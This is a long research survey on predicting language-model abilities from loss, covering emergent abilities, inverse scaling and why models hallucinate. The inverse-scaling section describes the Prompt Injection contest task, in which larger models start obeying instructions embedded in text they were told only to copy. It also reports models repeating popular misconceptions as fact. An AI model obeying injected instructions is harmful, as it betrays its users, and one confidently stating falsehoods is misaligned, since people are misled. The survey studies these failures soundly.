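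Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training corpora. They compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages.

The CoQA scores were the same in both plots, and only the loss assigned to each model had changed. The likely reason is that models predict text better when it resembles their training data. RedPajama contains code and C4 contains very little, so a RedPajama model can reach a given loss on code while it is still fairly weak at other things. A C4 model needs more parameters or more training to reach the same loss on code, and this also makes it better at CoQA. When loss is measured on C4 text instead, the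 C4 models are the ones that score lower on CoQA at the same loss.

The result on HellaSwag was similar but milder. With loss measured on C4, the models trained on the two corpora followed the same curve, but with loss measured on code, the C4 models seemed far better. Gadre and colleagues had reported that their exponential relationship held whether they measured loss on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb. All three contain a lot of web text, so switching among them is a much smaller change than switching to code.

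The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on experimental details. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another project on ten tasks that both had used, with loss measured on C4 in each case, and showed three tasks where the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' work but followed a clean curve in the other project, which gave models more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, improved as loss fell in Gadre and colleagues' work but showed no trend in the other project, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range. A task that appears to have no trend may therefore show improvement when researchers test a wider range of models.

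### Getting a better signal from small models

Measuring loss on a benchmark's reference answers gives a usable signal even when small models almost never answer correctly. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used models with 14 to 600 million parameters, too few to make much progress on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They gave the models each question and measured loss on the reference answer in bits per byte, rather than checking the models' own answers.

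Qin and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when fresh training text runs out, so they trained some models on repeated text and some on paraphrases. When they plotted bits per byte on reference answers against bits per byte on validation text, the points for all the models fell on a single curve. Average accuracy on five easier tasks also followed a single curve. They conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that once you know the loss, nothing else about the training helps predict capability.

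That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. All the models had the same basic design and were trained on one corpus or paraphrases of it, and the curves are averages over several tasks. Predicting the loss on a reference answer also doesn't show whether the model will produce a correct answer itself, which is harder to predict.

The first step, predicting loss, was also inexact. Qin and colleagues fitted their scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, and its loss predictions for models up to 20 times larger were typically off by about 8%. On the illustrative exponential curve above, predicting a loss of 2.16 nats when the true value is 2.0 would change the predicted error rate by 6 percentage points. Qin and colleagues' test was harder than the one in which Gadre and colleagues were off by 0.7%, because some of the models were trained on the same text up to 64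 times.

Benchmark reference answers also vary in quality as text. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tried to predict how 13- and 32-billion-parameter models would score on reasoning tasks from measurements of a 1-billion-parameter model. The small model's own accuracy predicted little. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it tended to fall with further training while the larger models improved.

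Loss on the reference answers explained about 85% of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on GSM8K and MATH500. It explained only about 14% to 21% on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and the science and engineering part of MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. GSM8K and MATH500 supply worked solutions, which resemble ordinary text. The other three are multiple-choice benchmarks with short reference answers.

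Koh and colleagues therefore had a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each problem and measured the small model's loss on that reasoning. They gave more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about, assuming that these matter more for solving the problem than layout or word choice. They paired the small model's weighted loss with the large model's score at each amount of training data, then fitted a curve to some of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

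The average error over six benchmarks was 1.4 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Predicting from the small model's accuracy gave errors of 3.7 and 19.8 points. Without the weights, the error was 1.5 points for both models, so most of the improvement came from using written reasoning.

These results overstate how well the method would forecast the scores of a model that nobody has trained yet. Koh and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from many points in the large model's training, so they were mostly estimating scores between ones they had already measured. In a second test, which was closer to a real forecast, they fitted curves for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset and used them unchanged to predict its scores after training on another.

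| Benchmark | Score with original data | Forecast for new data | Actual score with new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9% | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| MMLU Pro | 10.2% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 54.3% | 44.6% |

The forecasts correctly identified the better dataset for all five benchmarks. Their average error was 2.5 points, half the 5.0-point error from assuming the new data changed nothing. For MMLU Pro, however, that assumption would have been more accurate than the forecast, and the CommonsenseQA forecast was almost 10 points too high. With only two datasets, the test is too small to show how often such large errors happen.

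The method can work with even smaller models when the goal is to choose between datasets. Koh and colleagues ranked 25 datasets using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, then checked the ranking against models with 1.2 billion. They ordered about 81% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and used at most 1% of the compute that the best alternative needed for the same accuracy. They tested only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the harder benchmarks were too noisy at that size.

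### Forecasts that don't depend on average loss

Another approach skips the loss and fits task scores directly to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* lists OpenAI's GPT-4 report and work by Krajewski and colleagues (2025) among the attempts to do this. A direct fit keeps errors in the predicted loss from carrying over into the predicted score. But a fit based only on compute predicts the same score for two models trained with equal compute, even if one was trained much more efficiently, for example with a better balance of parameters and data. Loss reflects that difference. Lourie and colleagues note that models with the same loss tend to score alike even when they differ in size or in the number of training tokens. They also report that early direct fits often found a noisy relationship.

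The forecaster in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* is a small neural network with 19.5 million parameters. It learns the shape of score curves from earlier training runs instead of assuming an exponential or a sigmoid. The researchers, who include all three who wrote the audit, trained it on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. It predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the language model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens of validation text.

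The learned forecaster's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for sigmoid curves fitted to each task. The sigmoids had an advantage because the researchers gave them the true future loss instead of a predicted one. Their error therefore came entirely from the second step, from loss to score, whereas a real two-step forecast would also have an error in the loss. On MMLU, the learned forecaster was off by 2.0 points and the sigmoids by 3.6, hardly better than the 3.9 points that came from always predicting the average score in the training data.

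About 90% of the improvement over the sigmoids came from using a flexible network that took the run's earlier scores as input, and about 10% came from the probabilities of individual tokens in the validation text. A version given average probabilities instead did no better than one given nothing about the validation text. So once a developer has a run's early scores, the run's average loss seems to add little to a forecast of later scores.

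The sigmoids' errors were about four times as large for two unfamiliar model families as for new runs of familiar models. These families had up to 12 billion parameters and differed from the training runs in data, size or design. The learned forecaster did better on them. Its uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, since the ranges meant to contain 80% of scores contained 77.6%. The forecaster has been tested only on tasks where a model picks from a fixed set of answers, so its accuracy on open-ended tasks such as writing programs is unknown.

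It also has a narrower use than the two-step forecast, because a developer must finish a fifth of the expensive run before making a forecast. Even then, an average error of 2 points is large compared with the differences between many competing recipes. The learned forecaster correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids. A developer who used it to decide which run to continue would still pick the worse one almost a quarter of the time.

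## Abrupt gains on tasks while loss falls smoothly

Task scores are hardest to forecast when every small model scores at chance, because those scores give almost no sign of when improvement will begin. Researchers call an ability emergent when scores stay near chance and then suddenly improve, which is the breakthrough pattern in the audit by Lourie and colleagues. They disagree about whether the sudden rise comes from a change in the model or from the way people score it.

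### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extending the smaller models' trend would not predict it. Plotted against model scale, scores stay near chance up to some point and then rise well above chance.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on it, and scores rose sharply at that size, which took 2 × 10²² training operations. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ training operations.

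Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance after seeing one example. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its failure might be due to its architecture or to next-token prediction, but more scale was enough.

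The evidence for an apparent jump can be weak. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters and used roughly a tenth of the compute. Scores may have risen steadily between those two sizes or all at once, and two models aren't enough to tell which. Wei and colleagues also warned that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

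In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer, a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent. An exact match requires all ten tokens to be right, so its probability is p¹⁰. The loss on each answer token is −ln p, which gives

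exact match = p¹⁰ = e^(−10 × loss)

| Per-token accuracy, p | Loss per answer token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer errors per answer, and exact match rises by 11 percentage points. When p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the model makes only one and a half fewer errors per answer, but exact match rises by 49 points.

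Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it will usually look unable to do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, so they treated the formula as an approximation and tested its predictions on real models.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact accuracy on four- or five-digit answers jumped abruptly as the models got larger. When the same answers were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact accuracy. Accuracy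 also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

Their next tests used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that another researcher had compiled by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. Some of that share may reflect how often researchers use these two metrics.

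In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

They also created jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. Larger autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct images, had steadily lower reconstruction error. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly.

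These experiments show that a metric can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but they don't show that this explains every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already considered the explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw loss improving in small models whose scores had not moved, but they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would rise. Many emergent tasks are also classification tasks, which don't require long answers in which errors could build up.

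The jump still matters even if a smoother metric shows gradual improvement. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums gains little until most answers are entirely right.

People who ask whether emergence is real may be asking whether the score curve is sharp, whether the change inside the model is sharp, or whether anyone could have forecast the gain. The answers can differ, as in the ten-token example, where the exact-match curve is sharp even though p may have grown gradually, and anyone who knew how p grows with scale could have forecast the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore ties any claim of emergence to a particular sequence of models and a particular measured quantity.

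### Thresholds that remain under other metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size. Size had become a poor predictor of scores, since the newer LLaMA-13B could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks, six in each language.

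On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then began to climb. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models with at most 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens. These scored close to chance on the same four tasks at the end of training.

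Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed near chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement doesn't reflect any ability to answer the questions.

A model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each of the four options 25%, its score improves to 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. On MMLU and C-Eval, the models scored no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

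Du and colleagues suspect that the LaMDA result has the same flaw. They infer from the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks shown, and the smaller models' scores improved smoothly without the models getting better at the tasks. Loss on the correct option is open to a similar objection, because it can fall while the wrong options also become more probable.

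This is good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every threshold. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2 nats.

The study also doesn't show what the models learned at the threshold. MMLU and C-Eval require a model to handle the multiple-choice format as well as the subject, so the bend may partly reflect models learning the format. That can't explain the GSM8K result, since GSM8K requires a model to work out a number, but Du and colleagues checked continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice tests. The 2.2-nat threshold applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

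### Runs that learn a skill and runs that don't

Developers usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same model with different random seeds, which determine, among other things, the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Some copies acquired a skill that others did not.

One experiment trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters: those that handled the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

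An average score that rises smoothly with model size can hide sharp differences between individual models. Suppose a successful training run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the share of successful runs at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 0% and 90%, and the size at which the score jumps will depend partly on luck.

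The addition task also had a minimum network size. Highly successful runs first appeared when networks had three layers or, in a series that varied the width, two attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) per layer. Success became the most common result only in larger networks, so a chart with one run per size would overstate the size a network needs. On a counting task, wider networks did worse on average for a while because fewer of their runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

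All-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain the clusters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, the runs still formed two groups.

Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so they used a substitute to study MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer at random. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture:

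| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | MMLU scores across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or more |

With the 10% mixture, the loss on MMLU also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that it had a single peak (p < 0.001). But the training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer looking only at that loss would not have known which cluster a run belonged to.

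Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the sharp difference between runs in this experiment mainly reflects whether they learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, rather than knowledge of the subjects.

An experiment on grammar shows more clearly what the groups had learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead will produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every statement-to-question example in the training data fit both rules.

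On new sentences that distinguished the rules, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each applied one rule consistently, though not always the right one. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently.

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared finished models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the moment during training when a skill appears, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size.

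In one task, the model sees a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to predict the missing token. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training.

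At the same point, heads that had spread their attention roughly evenly over the text began to attend to the previous token or to the token that needed copying. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had much of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

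They also tested this bottleneck in an artificial task where they knew which earlier tokens mattered. Models had to work out a rule from earlier rows of coloured cells and use it to predict a row from the one before. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the models started to improve within about 100 steps.

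This is the most direct evidence here for sharp changes inside a model, but it has limits. Probability is a continuous measure, but it can make a steady fall in loss look abrupt. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 7 nats to 1, its probability rises from 0.1% to 37%, with most of the rise near the end. The attention experiment doesn't depend on that choice of measure, but it compares only two moments in training. The skills were also elementary, and the main analysis used one prompt per task. Different prompts for the same task showed jumps at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually.

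*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) offers theoretical support for sudden learning. In its simplified setting, loss drops discontinuously at around 300 training examples in a model with softmax attention, the standard kind, but the transition is continuous with linear attention, a simpler variant. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

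### How the loss stays smooth

A model can learn abruptly while its loss falls smoothly, because many small jumps at different points in training can add up to steady progress, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to find these jumps without knowing in advance which skills to look for. They tested it on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time, the groups corresponded to digit positions in the answer.

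One example may depend on several skills, so they also divided each change in loss into parts, each caused by the model's parameters moving in a particular direction. Grouping examples by these parts also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the loss on whole examples had not. The method found interpretable groups in English text too. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how models learn grammar, likewise suggests that a smooth loss on ordinary text can hide many transitions.

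A smooth fall in loss is compatible with both gradual and sharp changes inside the model, so it can't show which occurred. It also doesn't determine the shape of the score curve. In the ten-token example, the same fall in loss produces a steady decline in the number of wrong tokens and a steep rise in exact matches. In the grammar experiment, a model could answer every training question correctly with either rule, so low loss on those questions would not have shown whether it had learned the right one.

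### Forecasting an ability before it appears

A predictable loss is not enough to forecast an emergent ability, because a forecaster also needs to know at what loss the score will start to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to estimate that point from models that were still at or near chance. They described the score with a flat line that bends upwards:

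score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and A is the slope after the bend. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of the task, the bend moved to a higher loss, which means that weaker models could already beat chance. More examples moved it further. They fitted this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

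where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants.

The forecast worked in three steps:

1. They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model from different points in its training and fine-tuned each on different amounts of task data.
2. They fitted both formulas together to the resulting scores.
3. They extended the curve for E down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without any fine-tuning.

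They then checked the forecasts against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the actual bend on all four benchmarks. They also left out the later copies of the small model to measure how far ahead the method could predict. For MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked with models trained on about a quarter of the compute of the first successful model (4.3 and 3.9 times less, respectively). The margin was smaller for CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability (2.3 times), and CommonsenseQA (1.9 times).

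These results refute the strongest version of the claim that nobody can forecast emergent abilities. They also show that a gain can be abrupt and still predictable, since Snell and colleagues found emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even under a continuous metric.

The 0.1-nat standard for success was fairly generous, though. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 0.1 nats is about the difference in loss between models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens each. An error of that size could be as large as the gap across which the method was meant to predict, although many of the errors were much smaller. Snell and colleagues also note that OpenAI had forecast capabilities across a thousandfold increase in compute, but on tasks where the smaller models had already begun to improve.

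They applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, where nobody could check the forecast. LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. The method predicted that models trained the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

It remains unclear why fine-tuning moves the bend. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as the tasks given to AI agents.

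Differences between seeds also limit how certain a forecast can be. If 70% of training runs at a given size would acquire an ability, the best possible forecast is a 70% chance that the next run will acquire it, however accurately the developer predicts its loss. Snell and colleagues fitted their forecasts to copies from a single training run, so their error ranges don't include the effect of a different seed.

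## When better prediction makes answers worse

On some tasks, a model's answers get worse as its predictions improve. The expected loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70% of the passages that answer a certain question repeat a misconception and 30% give the correct answer:

| Model | Probability of the misconception | Probability of the correct answer | Expected loss |
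|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing about the question | 50% | 50% | 0.69 nats |
| Matches the text | 70% | 30% | 0.61 nats |
| Mostly truthful | 10% | 90% | 1.64 nats |

Training moves a model from the first row towards the second. This lowers its loss, but also lowers its chance of giving the correct answer from 50% to 30%. If it then always gives its most likely answer, it will always be wrong. The mostly truthful model has by far the highest loss.

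A good predictor also uses context. If the misconception is common on web forums but rare in medical textbooks, a prompt that resembles a textbook makes the correct answer more likely.

### Truthfulness and model size

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) described an early case in *TruthfulQA* and called it inverse scaling, meaning that a task score falls as models grow and their loss improves. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

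Human judges marked each answer as true or false, and as informative or not. An answer such as "no comment" counted as true but uninformative.

| GPT-3 model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Truthfulness fell with each increase in model size, but much of the fall occurred because smaller models gave more answers that were true but uninformative. At every size, between 19% and 22% of informative answers were true. The larger models still did more harm in one sense, since answers that were informative but false rose from 59% to 79% of all answers.

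The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them by discarding any that it consistently answered correctly. This filtering can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful, because truthfulness also fell from 43.6% to 26.8% between the smallest and largest models of GPT-Neo/J, a family not used for filtering. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the format of the questions wasn't the problem.

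A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%. But only 21.4% of its answers with that prompt were both true and informative, so most of the gain came from the model avoiding definite answers.

### A contest for tasks that get worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more cases, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, a plot of GPT-3 scores by model size, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then tested the entries on models that entrants couldn't use, including unreleased Anthropic models, to rule out quirks of a single model family. They also had crowd workers check the answers, because marking correct answers as wrong would make better models score lower. The workers agreed with the winning entries' answers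 at least 98% of the time.

Eleven of the 99 submissions won a third prize of $5,000. Nobody won a second or grand prize, mainly because no entry gave strong enough evidence of real-world consequences. Because the contest rewarded examples of inverse scaling, it can't show how common inverse scaling is. When Lourie and colleagues audited ordinary benchmarks, inverse scaling was just one of five kinds of irregular curve they found.

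McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes.

**Unwanted imitation** is the cause in the misconception example, where the model learns people's mistakes. In the task Modus Tollens, a prompt states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. The model must answer whether it follows that he has no pet. It does follow, but people often get such inferences wrong, and their mistakes may appear in the training text. This is weak evidence for imitation, though, because the right answer to every question is "yes", so a small model that always answers "yes" scores 100%.

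A strong prior makes a model repeat familiar text instead of following the prompt. In Memo Trap, the model has to change the last word of a well-known saying, for example by writing "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models predict the original saying better and are more likely to end it with "fonder".

**A distractor task** is an easier task that resembles the real one. The NeQA task inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, so that a model has to say, for example, what a beagle is not. Small models can't handle the format, so they guess. Somewhat larger models can answer the original question, but they overlook the "not" and score below chance.

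**Misleading examples** are correct examples that fit more than one rule. The prompt in Hindsight Neglect describes ten bets and labels each a good or bad decision, and in all ten the good bets win and the bad ones lose. The final question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happens to win. Larger models pick up the pattern that the labels match the outcomes and answer that the bet was a good decision.

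McKenzie and colleagues also tested copies of Anthropic's models saved during training. At every model size, scores on NeQA and Hindsight Neglect fell as the model learned from more text, so the trends were not only an effect of size. Scores on other tasks changed less regularly, and Modus Tollens scores changed direction several times within a training run.

### Scores that turn upward again

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores on six tasks were U-shaped, falling and then rising again as models grew. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout.

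The table gives accuracy on the four tasks described above, where guessing scores 50%. In the last column, the prompt included one example with its reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | 100.0% |
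| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 89.0% |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | 97.1% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can do the real task. They didn't test this explanation directly. It fits Hindsight Neglect well, but some of the other results are only loosely U-shaped. On four of the six tasks classed as U-shaped, the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

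Prompting helped more consistently than increasing model size. A single solved example, even one without reasoning steps, made the four remaining inverse scaling trends flat or U-shaped.

One of those four, Prompt Injection, shows why a trend can also turn for the worse. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. In the contest, models at first improved with scale as they learned to copy the pattern. Beyond about 10²¹ training operations, they got worse because they had become better at following instructions and began to obey the inserted ones.

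### What later models do

Post-training has reversed some of these trends. Anthropic further trained one of its early models to behave as if it had been prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Lin and colleagues report that this model's TruthfulQA scores rose again at the largest sizes, while the scores of the version without that training declined as GPT-3's had.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They revised the test because the old multiple-choice version was easy to game. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions, so high scores on that version are poor evidence of truthfulness.

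Post-training can also make a failure worse. In another prize-winning task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake. Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and McKenzie and colleagues found that performance fell more steeply with size in two model families trained on human ratings of their answers. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on Modus Tollens but below chance on Memo Trap, where it did worse than every GPT-3 model.

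Gema, Hägele and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the contest tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on the tasks with misleading examples were nearly perfect. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap when it reasoned at length. All three models had extensive post-training, so the results don't show how their base models would have done.

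Gema and colleagues also designed new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and includes irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. A model's pretraining loss doesn't change while it reasons, so this problem is different from the one in the contest.

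Newer evidence of inverse scaling with model size requires careful interpretation. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models did worse than smaller ones. These made up 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. The paper reports a very large average effect, but the problems were chosen because larger models did worse on them, which guarantees a gap. Some such problems would also turn up by chance in any large set.

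### Why a good predictor guesses

A model can state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other birthdays.

Suppose the text always states a date in such cases. A model that gives each of 365 dates equal probability has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, on the date. A more cautious model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. The model that guesses therefore has the lower loss, although its guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

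Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The model's error rate is at least the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data, minus three correction terms.

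Alan Turing showed that the singleton rate, the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once, estimates how often the next item will be new. If many items appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. For a language model, the singleton rate estimates how often it will be asked a question whose answer was not in its training data.

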